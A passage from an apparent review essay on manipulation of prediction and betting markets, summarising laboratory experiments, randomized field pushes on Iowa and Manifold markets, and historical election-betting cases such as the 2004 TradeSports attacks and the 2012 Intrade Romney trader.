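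The manipulators used different methods. In the last four manipulated periods, two pushed the price away from the truth, one pushed it towards the truth, and one kept it flat by accepting almost every bid and ask. Even so, periods with a manipulator averaged more trades than periods without one (26 compared with 16), and their prices stayed closer to 50.

The bids and asks remained informative with manipulators in the market. Manipulators took part in 57% of the trades but posted only 22% of the bids and asks, so most offers still came from people acting on their clues. Without manipulators, bids outnumbered asks by 1.8 on average when the share was worth 100, and asks outnumbered bids by 1.9 when it was worth nothing. With manipulators, asks outnumbered bids by 1.9 when the share was worth 100 and by 4.0 when it was worth nothing. The difference between those last two figures is statistically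 significant, though not by much (p = 0.043). The five highest-earning forecasters followed the balance of bids and asks and did not respond significantly to prices, while the five lowest-earning forecasters followed prices.

This would be hard to turn into a reliable rule. A forecaster who took a surplus of asks to mean that the share was worthless would have been wrong whenever it was worth 100. She would have needed to know how large a surplus was normal in a manipulated market. Deck and colleagues wonder whether a cleverer manipulator could exploit people's trust in bids and asks. In Oprea and colleagues' experiment, manipulators influenced the bids and asks more than the prices.

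Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind, which is a serious weakness. The 30 forecasters in the manipulated session all watched the same eight traders, so they don't amount to 30 separate tests of the market. Some of the gap between 0.69 and 0.02 could reflect an unusually weak group of traders. But the gap is large, and it shows that markets don't always resist manipulation as the earlier ones did.

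### Manipulators who made money

The argument that manipulation improves forecasts relies on manipulators losing money, because their losses attract opposing traders. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of the periods in which they were active, even though they weren't paid for making one. Ordinary traders lost 9% of their money on average in those periods. The manipulators knew what the share was worth, which helps explain their profits. In the models where manipulators lose on average, they don't have this knowledge.

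The profits in Veiga and Vorsatz (2008), *Aggregation and dissemination of information in experimental asset markets*, are harder to explain away. The manipulator was an uninformed robot that bought several shares at the start of each trading period and sold them later, whatever the price. This strategy profits only if other traders keep the price up long enough for the robot to sell. The robot did make a profit, and according to Deck and colleagues' summary, both the informed and the uninformed human traders lost money when it was present.

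The robot distorted prices much less than Deck and colleagues' manipulators did. Veiga and Vorsatz found that it raised the average price only when the asset had its lowest possible value and some traders knew that value for certain. Even then, it had no significant effect on the last price of the period. An uninformed manipulator can therefore earn money without much effect on a forecast taken from the closing price.

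### A push in the last ten seconds

In *Pricing accuracy, liquidity and trader behavior with closing price manipulation*, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš studied manipulators who wanted a high price at one moment. Fund managers sometimes have this incentive, because the closing price of the shares they hold determines their reported performance and fees. The experiment resembled Hanson, Oprea and Porter's, with twelve traders and an asset worth 20, 40 or 80. At most one of the traders was a manipulator. Her pay rose by 15 units for every unit by which the last price exceeded the median price, and her trading losses didn't count.

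The price was 4.8 units further from the true value on average through the period, and 10.3 units further in the last ten seconds, even though there were one-sixth as many manipulators as in Hanson, Oprea and Porter's markets. A 10.3-unit difference is 13% of the value of an asset worth 80 and 52% of the value of one worth 20. Manipulators often sold shares in the middle of the period to raise cash and then bought aggressively just before the close.

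The other traders knew that there might be a manipulator and which way she would push the price. Some seem to have prepared for her. In the last ten seconds, the number of shares on offer at the lowest asking price rose by 1.4, compared with an average of 2.7, though the evidence for this is weak and the extra shares didn't stop her. This was partly because traders had trouble recognising her. At the end of each period, they guessed whether a manipulator had been present, winning 50 units if they were right and losing 50 if they were wrong. When a manipulator had been present, only 49% guessed correctly.

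Comerton-Forde and Putniņš also looked at periods in which a manipulator was possible but absent. Prices were no less accurate than in markets where everyone knew there was no manipulator, but people traded less and the gap between the best bid and the best ask was wider. The prospect of a manipulator made traders more cautious, which is the opposite of what Hanson and Oprea's model predicts. The traders couldn't respond by learning more about the asset, and a possible manipulator made it harder to learn from other people's orders.

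Punishment worked better than opposing traders did. In some sessions, if at least eight of the eleven other participants suspected a manipulator, she paid a penalty equal to what she would have gained. Under this rule, about a fifth of the potential manipulators chose not to trade, and the rest pushed prices less hard. Prices were no longer significantly less accurate than in the markets without manipulators, though liquidity did not recover.

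### The harm done by suspicion

A forecast can also fail because nobody believes it. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), "managers" had to choose a policy after seeing the market's trading prices.

The researchers wanted markets that worked well before any manipulator arrived, so they used a different kind of contract. Each of three possible states of the world, X, Y and Z, had its own security, which paid 10 units if that state was the true one. Four of the eight traders learned that one of the two false states could be ruled out, and the other four learned that the other could be. After two minutes of trading, four managers each voted either for a policy designed for X, Y or Z or for the status quo. The right policy paid each manager 400 units, a wrong one cost each of them 400, and the status quo paid 100. A manager should therefore vote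 for a policy only if she is at least 62.5% sure it is right.

In some rounds, two of the traders were manipulators. They gained 1,000 units if the managers chose the policy for the state the manipulators knew to be false, and lost 400 if the managers chose the right one. In half the sessions, everyone learned at the start of each round whether manipulators were present. In the other half, the managers and ordinary traders knew only that there was a 50% chance that manipulators were present.

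Choo and colleagues calculated what managers' actual votes would have earned if each vote had decided the outcome, and compared this with what managers could have earned by trusting the highest-priced security.

| Market | Highest price identified the true state | Votes that followed it | Payoff from trusting prices | Payoff from actual votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knew | 93% | 89% | 343 | 312 |
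| No manipulators, but people suspected them | 95% | 76% | 374 | 237 |
| Manipulators, and everyone knew | 75% | 59% | 180 to 230 | Below 100 |
| Manipulators, but others weren't sure | 68% | 58% | 130 to 175 | Below 100 |

The second row shows that suspicion alone can do harm. Prices were as informative as in the markets known to be clean, if anything slightly more so. Yet managers gave up 37% of what they could have earned, because they voted for the status quo or for a policy that the prices didn't support. They chose the right policy in 76% of these markets, compared with 93% when they knew there were no manipulators. This difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065), but the increase in votes for the status quo is significant.

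The managers would have earned more by trusting prices more, even though over half the markets had manipulators and the managers didn't know which ones. When Choo and colleagues combined both kinds of market, always following the highest price would have earned 242 units on average, far more than the status quo, while the managers' actual votes earned less than 160. Their caution might have protected them in the manipulated markets, but not enough to make up for what they lost in the clean ones.

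Manipulators distorted prices and persuaded some managers, with 21% to 26% of votes going to the policy the manipulators wanted. Managers made matters worse by often voting against the prices, which still identified the true state often enough to be worth following. When everyone knew about the manipulators, 30% of votes went to a policy that the prices did not favour. The managers earned less than they would have by ignoring the market and always keeping the status quo.

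The managers had some reason for doubt, since the status quo was the better choice in the manipulated markets in five of the fourteen sessions. They could have been more selective by looking at the size of the price differences. When the highest price was at least four times the second highest, it identified the true state in 25 of the 28 manipulated markets. Choo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Maciejovsky and Budescu (2020) in which markets withstood manipulation better than discussion groups, but both participants and outside observers trusted the groups more.

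This complicates Hanson's argument that people should expect and welcome manipulation. The traders who correct a price need to know that a manipulator may be present, but the same knowledge can lead decision-makers to ignore a good forecast.

### Why the experiments disagree

Most of these experiments differ in several ways at once, so any explanation of the split involves some guesswork. The most important difference is probably how the manipulator's goal related to the truth. Oprea and colleagues set the target independently of the tickets' value, and it matched the true value in eight of the sixteen rounds. Manipulators who swayed an observer were therefore as likely to push them towards the right answer as away from it, so average accuracy might not fall even if the manipulators had real influence. Deck and colleagues' manipulators earned money only from mistakes, and Choo and colleagues'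 manipulators wanted a policy that they knew to be wrong, so in both experiments successful manipulation always did harm.

This also matters for the theory. Hanson and Oprea can treat a manipulator as noise because they assume her wishes are unrelated to the truth. That may be true of a candidate who wants to look popular whether or not he is going to win, but it isn't true of a company that knows its product will fail and wants the market to predict success.

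The manipulators in the damaging experiments also had more to gain relative to what they could lose. In Oprea and colleagues' markets, the largest possible bonus was 200 units, and a trader's starting cash and tickets were worth about 300. In Choo and colleagues' markets, the starting holdings were worth 250 units, but manipulators were 1,400 units better off if the managers chose the manipulators' preferred policy instead of the right one. Deck and colleagues, like Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, did not count trading losses against the manipulator's pay. A large stake outside the market is realistic when a price influences an election or a government's decision, but less so for most questions people bet on.

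Timing explains why a single manipulator could do so much harm in Comerton-Forde and Putniņš's markets. Hanson, Oprea and Porter's manipulators had to raise the median price, which meant holding it up for much of the period while others sold to them. A manipulator of the closing price only has to outbid the others for the last few seconds, and nobody can trade after the close. Huang and Shoham identified this advantage of moving last in their model.

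Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, found that the last move mattered in a different setting. Suppose a manager will hire whichever of two developers has the higher market odds of finishing a project on time, and will cancel all bets on the other. Market prices put A's chance at 60% and B's at 80%, but a trader believes A's chance is really 70%. He can't profit from that belief if the manager hires B, so he raises A's price to 70 cents and pushes B's below 70. The manager then hires A and cancels the bets on B, so the trader expects a profit on A and loses nothing on his misleading bets on B.

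In Teschner and colleagues' online experiment, people manipulated in this way when they traded alone and the higher price settled the decision. The manipulation disappeared when the researchers added one more trader, because nobody could be sure of making the last trade and a false bet became risky. These traders had no outside stake in the decision, however, and Teschner and colleagues note that Gimpel and Teschner (2013) did find manipulation when traders had one. The order of trading can matter even without an outside incentive. In *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Jian and Sami (2012) found that markets with a fixed sequence of trades combined people's information more accurately.

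Knowing for certain that a manipulator is present seems to help traders only a little. Only Choo and colleagues varied this directly. In their experiment, the highest price identified the true state in 75% of markets when everyone knew about the manipulators and 68% when they didn't. Traders who knew could counter the manipulation slightly, but they still couldn't tell a false bid from a sincere one. Hanson, Oprea and Porter's traders had an easier task because they knew the direction of the bias and could subtract it.

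Some of the disagreement may also come from how well the markets worked without manipulators. In Hanson, Oprea and Porter's sessions, prices barely responded to the asset's value, so manipulators could do little to make them less accurate. In Choo and colleagues' markets, the highest price was right more than nine times in ten without manipulators, so any damage was easy to see.

Opposing traders had very little time in the experiments where manipulation did damage. Trading lasted two minutes in Choo and colleagues' markets, three in Deck and colleagues' and just over three in Comerton-Forde and Putniņš's. No one could bring in more money, look for new information or come back the next day to bet against a suspicious price. Traders can do all of these things in a market that stays open for weeks, if they notice the opportunity and think it is worth taking.

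## Field experiments that placed uninformed bets in running markets

Several researchers have placed bets in markets that were already running, choosing a side without using any information about the event. They did this to test whether traders undo the resulting price change when they have more time than the few minutes a laboratory market lasts.

Recorded cases of manipulation rarely show how long its effect on the price lasts, because nobody knows what the price would have done otherwise. Suppose a campaign buys heavily, its candidate's price jumps from 50 to 55 cents, and a week later it is back at 50. Opposing traders may have reversed the push, or bad news alone may have lowered the price. Campaigns also choose when to buy, and if they buy when their candidate is slipping, the effect will seem to fade faster than it does. If a researcher instead chooses at random whether to push a price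 up or down, news will favour the upward and downward bets about equally often. With enough bets, any lasting difference in price between the two groups must come from the bets themselves.

### Racetrack bets cancelled before the race

At a racetrack, people who backed the winner split the pool of all bets on the race, minus the track's cut. A horse's odds therefore depend on its share of the pool. In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), Camerer bet $500 or $1,000 on a horse, left the bet in place for about 12 minutes and cancelled it before the race. He compared each horse he bet on with a control horse that had started at similar odds.

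The bets visibly changed the odds and seemed to draw a little extra money to the horse, but the net effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant. Camerer gave two explanations, both consistent with this result. In a 1996 working paper on the same research, *Can Asset Markets be Manipulated?*, he concluded that bettors had not mistaken the bets for information. By 1998 he thought that some bettors had made that mistake and others hadn't, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out.

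Because Camerer cancelled his bets, his experiment tests only whether a bet persuades other people. Suppose bettors have put $10,000 into the pool, including $1,000 on one horse. Another $500 on that horse raises its share from 10% to 14.3%, and cancelling the $500 returns the share to 10% if nobody else reacts. The bet can still affect the share after it is cancelled only if other bettors have followed it. Bettors also had plenty of time to forget the bet, since roughly half the money arrived in the last three minutes before a race.

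Early bets at a racetrack may do unusually little to persuade other bettors. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) points out that a bettor with inside knowledge should wait until the last moment, because anyone who copies him reduces his winnings. He has no such reason to wait in a prediction market, where his contract pays a fixed amount, so a large early trade there is more likely to look informed.

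### Eleven trades in the Iowa Electronic Market

Rhode and Strumpf ran an experiment during the 2000 US presidential election and left their bets in place. They used the Iowa Electronic Market, a small real-money exchange at the University of Iowa that limits each person's investment to $500. About a thousand people traded a total of $167,000 in its presidential markets.

The exchange offered two kinds of contract on the election. A winner-take-all contract paid $1 if the candidate got the most votes nationally, and a vote-share contract paid according to the candidate's share of the vote. Since both depended on the same vote count, real news about a candidate should have moved both prices.

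Rhode and Strumpf made 11 trades about ten days apart, four in winner-take-all contracts, three in vote-share contracts and four in both. They used the last digit of the previous day's Dow Jones stock index to choose which party to favour, except on October 28, when they sold everything they held. They usually put about $240 into a winner-take-all trade, which was 28% of an average day's volume, and $120 into a vote-share trade, which was nearly twice an average day's volume. Their trades totalled $3,116, about 2% of all the trading in these markets. They traded late in the evening, when few people were watching and it was hard to check whether news had broken, to give the price changes a good chance of lasting.

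When the researchers pushed the price of only one contract, the other contract's price showed how traders had interpreted the push. If nobody was watching, the pushed price would stay at its new level and the other wouldn't move. If traders mistook the push for news, both prices would move and stay at their new levels. If traders were watching and saw no news in the push, the pushed price would return to its old level and the other wouldn't move.

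The results fit the last of these. Across all 11 trades, the price of the pushed contract rose by an average of 4% in half an hour, or 2 cents on a 50-cent contract. Rhode and Strumpf reversed the sign for trades that pushed a price down. Half of the increase disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve. When they pushed only one contract, the other rose by about half a percent at first, which is within the noise, and was slightly below its starting price 45 minutes later.

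The effects of some trades took longer to fade. Trades in the second half of the campaign moved prices by 8%, and about half of that change remained after five hours, but none after a day. Rhode and Strumpf found this surprising because the market had grown by then and more people should have been watching. They suggest that newer traders were easier to fool. Trading both contracts at once also affected prices for about a day, perhaps because a person with real inside news would buy both.

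Eleven trades in one election are too few to rule out a small lasting effect. After two hours, Rhode and Strumpf could no longer distinguish the average effect from zero, even though half of it remained. Prices were also moving for other reasons. On July 20, the Democratic winner-take-all contract had fallen by 9.2 cents in the three hours before they started selling it, and it fell by 7.4 cents while they traded. Movements like this would average out over hundreds of trades, but they may not over 11.

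### Pushes in 817 Manifold markets

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi ran their experiment on enough markets for chance movements to average out. The markets were on Manifold, a website where users create markets on topics from the war in Ukraine to Taylor Swift. Users bet with a play currency called Mana, which they could buy at 100 per dollar and convert into charitable donations at the same rate, but not into cash. Manifold also ranks users by their earnings, and many care about doing well. Its prices have been well calibrated, with events priced at about 40% happening about 40% of the time.

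Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In one group they bought enough shares to raise the price by 5 percentage points, in another they lowered it by 5 points, and in the third they did nothing. Each market had at least ten traders and at least 30 days left to run, and they excluded any where it would have cost more than 200 Mana ($2) to move the price that far. They recorded prices hourly for 30 days and again 60 days after each bet.

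Immediately after the bets, the gap between the raised and lowered markets was 10 points. The table shows how much of it survived.

| Time after the bet | Gap between raised and lowered markets | Share of the push that survived | 95% confidence interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 75% | 6.6 to 8.4 |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 69% | 5.1 to 8.6 |
| 60 days, all markets | 5.6 points | 56% | 2.9 to 8.2 |
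| 60 days, markets still open | 5.9 points | 59% | 3.6 to 8.1 |

The interval for 60 days is wide, but it rules out a full recovery. The effect is much stronger than Rasooly and Rozzi had predicted. In their preregistered plan, also called *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, they expected a gap of only about 3 points after a week. The result also contradicts the 2004 review by Wolfers and Zitzewitz, who concluded that manipulation attempts had little effect on prices except briefly.

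The comparison with the untouched markets is less precise. After a week, prices were 4.4 points higher in the raised markets than in the untouched ones and 3.1 points lower in the lowered ones, but the difference in size between these two effects could be due to chance. After 60 days, the raised markets were still about 4.4 points higher, but the lowered ones were only 1.2 points lower, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

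Some kinds of market recovered faster than others.

| Feature of the market | Share of the push undone after a week, with the feature | Without it | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone had traded in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| The forecasting site Metaculus had the same question | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |
| Number of traders at or above the median | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
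| Number of comments at or above the median | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |
| Total trading volume at or above the median | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |

All five differences are in the direction Rasooly and Rozzi expected, but only the one for recent trading is statistically significant by the usual test. They also couldn't assign these features at random. A question that appears on Metaculus, for instance, probably has clearer rules and attracts more careful forecasters, either of which could speed up the recovery.

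In their plan for a follow-up experiment, which has the same main title, *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi report that only 104 of the 556 markets they had pushed had any trading in the previous 24 hours. Many of the pushes may have lasted because nobody traded to undo them. Rasooly and Rozzi had no linked contracts like the ones in Iowa, so they couldn't tell how often traders failed to notice a push and how often they believed it. But inattention can't fully explain why the pushes lasted, because about half of the push also survived the week in markets with recent trading, and 63% of it survived in the quarter of markets with the most traders.

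### Why traders undo only part of a push

In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a bet's effect on the price can last even when traders are paying attention, because they dislike risk and have limited money, and because they may treat the price itself as evidence.

The first reason depends on the cost of moving a price back. On Manifold, people trade with an automated market maker, a program that holds stocks of "yes" and "no" shares. Each share pays 1 Mana if its answer is right. The price of a yes share is the number of no shares divided by the total number in stock. When someone pays for yes shares, the program turns the payment into equal numbers of yes and no shares and adds them to its stocks. It then hands over yes shares until the product of the two stocks is back to its previous value.

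Suppose the program starts with 1,000 yes shares and 1,000 no shares, so the price is 50%. A manipulator pays 105.5 Mana for 201 yes shares. That leaves 904.5 yes shares and 1,105.5 no shares, and raises the price to 55%. To bring it back to 50%, an opposing trader has to pay 95.5 Mana for 201 no shares. If 50% was the right price, those shares are worth 100.5 Mana on average. The trader therefore risks 95.5 Mana for an average profit of 5 Mana, worth 5 cents.

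A trader who dislikes risk won't stake most of his money for such a small expected profit. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market with these stocks and 11 traders who had 100 Mana each. The traders' estimates of the event's probability were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and they took turns in random order to adjust their bets. After a push from 50% to 55%, the price settled at about 53%, so the traders undid only 40% of the push. When there were 61 traders, each could take a small part of the risk, and together they undid 82%.

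The other reason is that traders learn from the price. In the model, a trader whose own estimate is π sees the price p and adopts the belief

λp + (1 − λ)π

where λ is the weight he gives to the price. Suppose his own estimate is 40% and λ is 0.4. When the price is 50%, he believes 44%, so he thinks the price is 6 points too high. After a push to 55%, he believes 46% and thinks the price is 9 points too high. The push has increased his disagreement with the price by only 3 points, whereas it would have increased by the full 5 if he had ignored the price. He therefore bets less against it.

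In the simulation with 11 traders, a weight of 0.4 reduced the share of the push that traders undid from 40% to 33%, and a weight of 0.8 reduced it to 16%. At a weight of 1, traders had no opinions of their own and undid none of the push.

Markets with a counterpart on Metaculus seemed to recover faster, perhaps because traders who can look up the same question elsewhere have less need to learn from the price. Agreement among traders also helps recovery. When all 11 simulated traders believed that the probability was 50% and ignored the price, they undid 52% of the push.

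Traders in Rasooly and Rozzi's model, unlike those in Hanson and Oprea's, never consider that a manipulator may have moved the price. Rasooly and Rozzi's model probably describes the Manifold traders better, because they had no warning that anyone would place random bets.

### The follow-up with dollars

Manifold's play currency could explain the slow recovery, since people might not bother to correct a price when the reward is charity donations and a better ranking. Rasooly and Rozzi got a chance to check this in September 2024, when Manifold announced markets in a new currency called Sweepcash. Users could exchange it for dollars at about one to one, minus a 5% fee.

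Between December 2024 and February 2025, they pushed 110 of these markets up or down at random. They used 4-point pushes instead of 5-point ones because their first results were already circulating and repeated 5-point moves might have looked suspicious. The pushes cost $15.72 on average and $175 at most. There were too few Sweepcash markets to leave a third untouched, so they could only compare the raised markets with the lowered ones.

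In the Sweepcash markets, the gap fell from 8 points to 5.9 after one day and to 4.6, or 58% of its original size, after six days. Prices seem to have recovered faster than in the Mana markets, but the sample is too small to be sure. The confidence interval for the six-day gap runs from 1.8 to 7.5 points. Rasooly and Rozzi have seven-day prices for only 89 Sweepcash markets because Manifold suspended most of them in February 2025.

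Sweepcash markets may have recovered faster mainly because they were more active than most of the Mana markets, rather than because traders could win money. Among markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours, traders reversed 43% of the bets' effect on prices in Sweepcash and 51% in Mana. The chance to win money therefore doesn't appear to have made traders much keener to correct prices, at least when they could win only a few dollars.

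### Why the pushes faded in Iowa and lasted on Manifold

The size of the push doesn't explain the difference between Iowa and Manifold. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their pushes lasted partly because they were small, and that traders would find a very large one implausible and reverse it. But Rhode and Strumpf's pushes were even smaller, moving winner-take-all prices by about 2.5 cents and vote-share prices by 0.3 cents, and prices returned to their old levels within a day. None of the experiments compared small and large pushes in the same kind of market.

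The number of traders probably matters more. Iowa's presidential markets had about a thousand active traders, who bought and sold around $870 of winner-take-all contracts on an average day. The average Manifold market had 27 traders by the time of the push, and on most days nobody traded in it.

The method of trading may have widened the gap. In Iowa, people traded with each other by posting offers. If a manipulator bought all the cheapest shares, another trader could offer a few more at the old price, and the next sale would bring the quoted price back down. On Manifold, people trade with an automated market maker, and the price stays where the last trade left it until another bet moves it back.

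Iowa's traders could also consult outside estimates from opinion polls and a second contract on the same vote, while only 9% of the Manifold markets had a counterpart on Metaculus. Racetrack bettors can draw on long experience of similar races, so they may broadly agree on what the odds should be, which would make them harder to mislead.

Time to resolution may also matter. A bettor at a racetrack finds out within minutes whether he was right to oppose a price. On Manifold, the opposing trader in the earlier example might have to tie up 95.5 Mana for a year to earn an average of 5, and he probably has better uses for it. But the Iowa results don't support this explanation, because the pushes closest to the election faded most slowly.

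None of this shows how a push would fare in a market with millions of dollars at stake. Rasooly and Rozzi's model suggests that it might last longer there. A 5-point push costs more, so opposing traders also have to stake more to undo it, and they may think that anyone who spends so much must know something. In the model, recovery depends on how much money the opposing traders have compared with the cost of reversing the push. If a market becomes more liquid without attracting more of these traders, both pushing the price and correcting it become harder.

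### Persistence and accuracy

These experiments measure how long a single bet affects the price when nobody expects it. Hanson's case for manipulation rests on the extra trading and research that people do when they expect manipulation. Traders couldn't respond in advance to secret bets, and the profit from correcting a bet of $2 or less would hardly have paid for anyone's research afterwards. The slow price recovery on Manifold is therefore evidence against traders quickly correcting every uninformed bet, but not against Hanson's argument.

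A determined manipulator might also do better than Rasooly and Rozzi, who traded only once in each market. She could bet again whenever the price moved back, and vary the size of her bets to avoid suspicion.

None of the researchers tested whether their bets made forecasts less accurate. A price that returns to its old level may still be wrong, and Iowa's traders once badly mispriced a contract without any manipulation. On election night in 2000, television networks declared that George W. Bush had won the Electoral College, and his winner-take-all contract rose to nearly $1. But the contract paid according to the popular vote, which he was losing. Traders had apparently misunderstood the rules, and they didn't correct the price until the next day.

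The loss of accuracy on Manifold was probably tiny. Suppose a price is wrong by e, and a random bet moves it up or down by d with equal probability. Its average squared error is then

½(e + d)² + ½(e − d)² = e² + d²

so the bet adds d² to the expected Brier score, however accurate the price was to begin with. After a week, the gap of 7.5 points meant that prices were typically about 3.75 points from where they would otherwise have been. That adds about 0.0014 to the Brier score, when a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The damage grows with the square of the push, so a 20-point push that survived equally well would add 0.0225, or 16 times as much. Rasooly and Rozzi never tried one that large.

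## Recorded attempts to move election betting prices

People with a stake in an election have pushed prices much harder than researchers have. In October 2004, one trader cut George W. Bush's price on a betting exchange by 44 points in about three minutes. Such cases show what people do when they have a real reason to move a price, though outsiders usually have to guess the trader's motive.

### Party money in New York and Berlin

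New York had a large election betting market between 1880 and 1944, mostly before scientific polling began, and its newspapers reported the odds almost daily in the weeks before a vote. In the busiest year, 1916, people bet $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Politicians took part openly, and around 1900 the papers printed bettors' names and stakes. Some bet out of loyalty, including Richard Croker, who ran Tammany Hall, the city's Democratic organisation. He made well-publicised bets on William Jennings Bryan in 1900 although he didn't favour him.

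Tammany Hall and Republicans on Wall Street each reputedly kept a betting fund. In 1916, Democrats complained that someone was sending money to Wall Street to worsen Woodrow Wilson's odds. One of them said many farmers upstate were now afraid to vote for Wilson in case he lost and people found out how they had voted.

Besides running the Iowa experiment, Rhode and Strumpf collected 3,701 price reports from the New York market and found 46 accusations of manipulation in newspapers. In 19 of these, the accused had supposedly placed real bets to move the odds. The other 27 concerned cheaper tricks. In a wash bet, two confederates bet with each other at false odds for publicity. In a bluff, someone offered a bet at false odds and withdrew it if anybody accepted. Rhode and Strumpf found that these tricks had little or no meaningful effect on prices.

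Accusations of real betting did coincide with price changes. In presidential races, the Democrat's price fell by about 2 points on the day of the alleged Republican bets and recovered the next day. When Democrats were accused, their candidate's price rose by about 12 points over two days. Half of that rise disappeared a day later, and about a third remained five days after the alleged bets.

Rhode and Strumpf conclude that prices returned to near their old level within days, but the evidence is weaker for the whole sample, which includes races for governor and mayor. In that sample, the Democrat's price rose by about 7 points around an alleged Democratic push and was still more than 5 points higher after five days. Half of the accusations of real manipulation concerned the last four days of a campaign, so even a push that faded within a week could last until people voted. A reporter or a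 rival party may also have mistaken some price responses to real news for manipulation.

The odds still forecast well. In 79% of the price reports that weren't at even money, the candidate was priced above 50% and won or was priced below 50% and lost. However, candidates priced just above 50% won less often than those priced just below it. Rhode and Strumpf suggest that parties may have overpaid to make narrow underdogs look like front-runners, though the pattern is weak enough that it could be due to chance.

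The FDP, a small liberal party, seems to have tried something similar in the Berlin state election of 1999, when two election markets were running. German parties generally need 5% of the vote to enter a state parliament, so a small party can lose voters who expect it to fall short and don't want to waste their votes. An email on the FDP members' mailing list encouraged people to buy the party's contracts, and a subscriber forwarded it to the team running one of the markets. Trading then picked up in every party's contracts, not only the FDP's, so the increase doesn't show that members acted on the email. The FDP won 2.2% of the vote.

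### Two attacks on Bush's price in 2004

TradeSports, an exchange based in Dublin, ran the most influential market on the 2004 US presidential election. Its main contract paid $10 if Bush won, and the exchange quoted the price on a scale from 0 to 100. Shortly after 2:30 pm on Friday, October 15, the price fell from 54 to 40, recovered to 50 and then dropped to 10. A week earlier, it had fallen only about 5 points in response to a debate that many commentators thought Bush had lost. The price hadn't moved in the hour before the October 15 fall, and TradeSports later confirmed that a single investor's sales had caused it.

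Rhode and Strumpf found that the price was indistinguishable from its earlier level within five minutes of the first sale. A smaller fall on September 13 lasted longer, fading about 45 minutes after the selling ended.

They didn't know when, or whether, the seller bought his contracts back, so they calculated the best result he could have had by buying them back immediately at the next recorded prices. The last row of the table adds the opposite case, in which one seller made all the sales, kept his position until the election and had to pay out when Bush won.

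| | September 13 | October 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price | 12.8 points in 14 minutes | 44 points in about 3 minutes |
| Contracts sold | 6,887 | 4,416 |
| Value at the selling prices | $40,247 | $21,000 |
| Best result from buying back at once | Gain of $1,635 | Loss of $2,736 |
| Result of holding until Bush won | Loss of about $28,600 | Loss of about $23,200 |

The September seller could have made 4% because other traders were slow to restore the price. Rhode and Strumpf doubt that he did, since he would have had to buy before everyone else who wanted cheap contracts.

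They also point out that the October attack may have succeeded as publicity. It involved about $20,000 and got into the Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. The attack may have cost less than $20,000, because that was the value of the contracts sold, not the amount lost. But the coverage followed a press release in which TradeSports complained of "rogue traders" driving down Bush's price, so readers learned that somebody had attacked the market, which was unlikely to persuade them that John Kerry was winning.

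A manipulator would gain more if journalists quoted the false price as a forecast. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, looked for this by matching 173.7 million trades on Polymarket, a large cryptocurrency-based exchange, to news articles from 2024 and 2025. In the three days after a price jump of at least 5 points with heavy one-sided trading, articles cited the market's odds about 33% more often than normal for that market. News about the event could have caused both the jump and the citations, so this doesn't show that traders can create coverage.

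Ibrahim and Zaki also divided the amount of trading that accompanied a 5-point move by the chance that an article would cite the market within a week. The result was between $0.7 million and $1 million for both obscure and prominent markets, because markets that are cheap to move are rarely cited in the news. That is far more than $20,000, but it measures money traded, and a manipulator would normally lose only part of it.

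### The Romney buyer on Intrade

The largest known loss by a suspected manipulator came in 2012 on Intrade, the successor to TradeSports. In *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) analysed every trade in Intrade's presidential market over two years, using data that identified accounts by number but not by name. One trader, whom they call Trader B, bet almost exclusively on Mitt Romney and against Barack Obama, and lost $6,882,186. Trader B supplied about a quarter of all the money bet on Romney, and a third in the last two weeks.

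For the last few months of the campaign, Obama's price on Intrade was 5 to 10 points lower than on Betfair, a larger exchange with almost identical contracts. Rothschild and Sethi don't show that Trader B caused the whole gap, but his influence on Election Day is clear. By mid-afternoon, Intrade had standing offers to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30 and to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71. Anyone who wanted to push Obama's price above 71 first had to buy all the Obama contracts on offer. His Intrade price therefore barely moved for hours, while his Betfair price rose as results came in. Trader B spent over $375,000 in the 90 minutes after 7:30 pm to hold the Intrade price in place. At 9 pm, as voting ended in Colorado, he withdrew, and Obama's price jumped to the Betfair level. Trader B came back about an hour later and opened another gap.

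Opposing traders had good reasons not to close the gap sooner. Someone who bought Obama on Intrade and sold him on Betfair had to keep money on both exchanges, in two currencies, until the election. On election day, buying up the Obama contracts on offer would have taken over $100,000, and nobody could transfer new money to Intrade at short notice. As the theory predicts, Trader B's losses went to the people who bet against him, and the most successful of them made $867,059. But a gap of several points stayed open for months despite the prospect of such profits.

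Rothschild and Sethi consider three explanations for Trader B's behaviour. He may have thought that Romney would win, but in that case he could have bought more cheaply on Betfair, although Americans found that exchange difficult to use. He may have been insuring himself against losses elsewhere if Romney won, for instance on a bet that share prices would fall. This would have made sense in 2004, when share prices rose and fell with Bush's chances. In 2012, however, share prices slipped during a debate that Obama lost badly and rose modestly when he won the election. Rothschild and Sethi find it more plausible that Trader B wanted Romney to look competitive to help with fundraising, morale and turnout.

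Rothschild and Sethi doubt that the trader achieved any such aim, because people were posting pictures of the strange offers online that afternoon and anyone could compare Intrade with Betfair. In another version of the paper, they call the attempt "modestly successful" but judge that the market still forecast accurately.

His $6.9 million loss was also larger than he could have expected. He traded about 2.06 million contracts and held nearly all of them to the end, so a Romney victory would have earned him about $13 million. If Betfair's prices were right and the gap applied to all his trades, he overpaid by 50 cents to $1 per contract, so his expected loss was $1 million to $2 million and the rest was bad luck.

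### The Trump buyer on Polymarket

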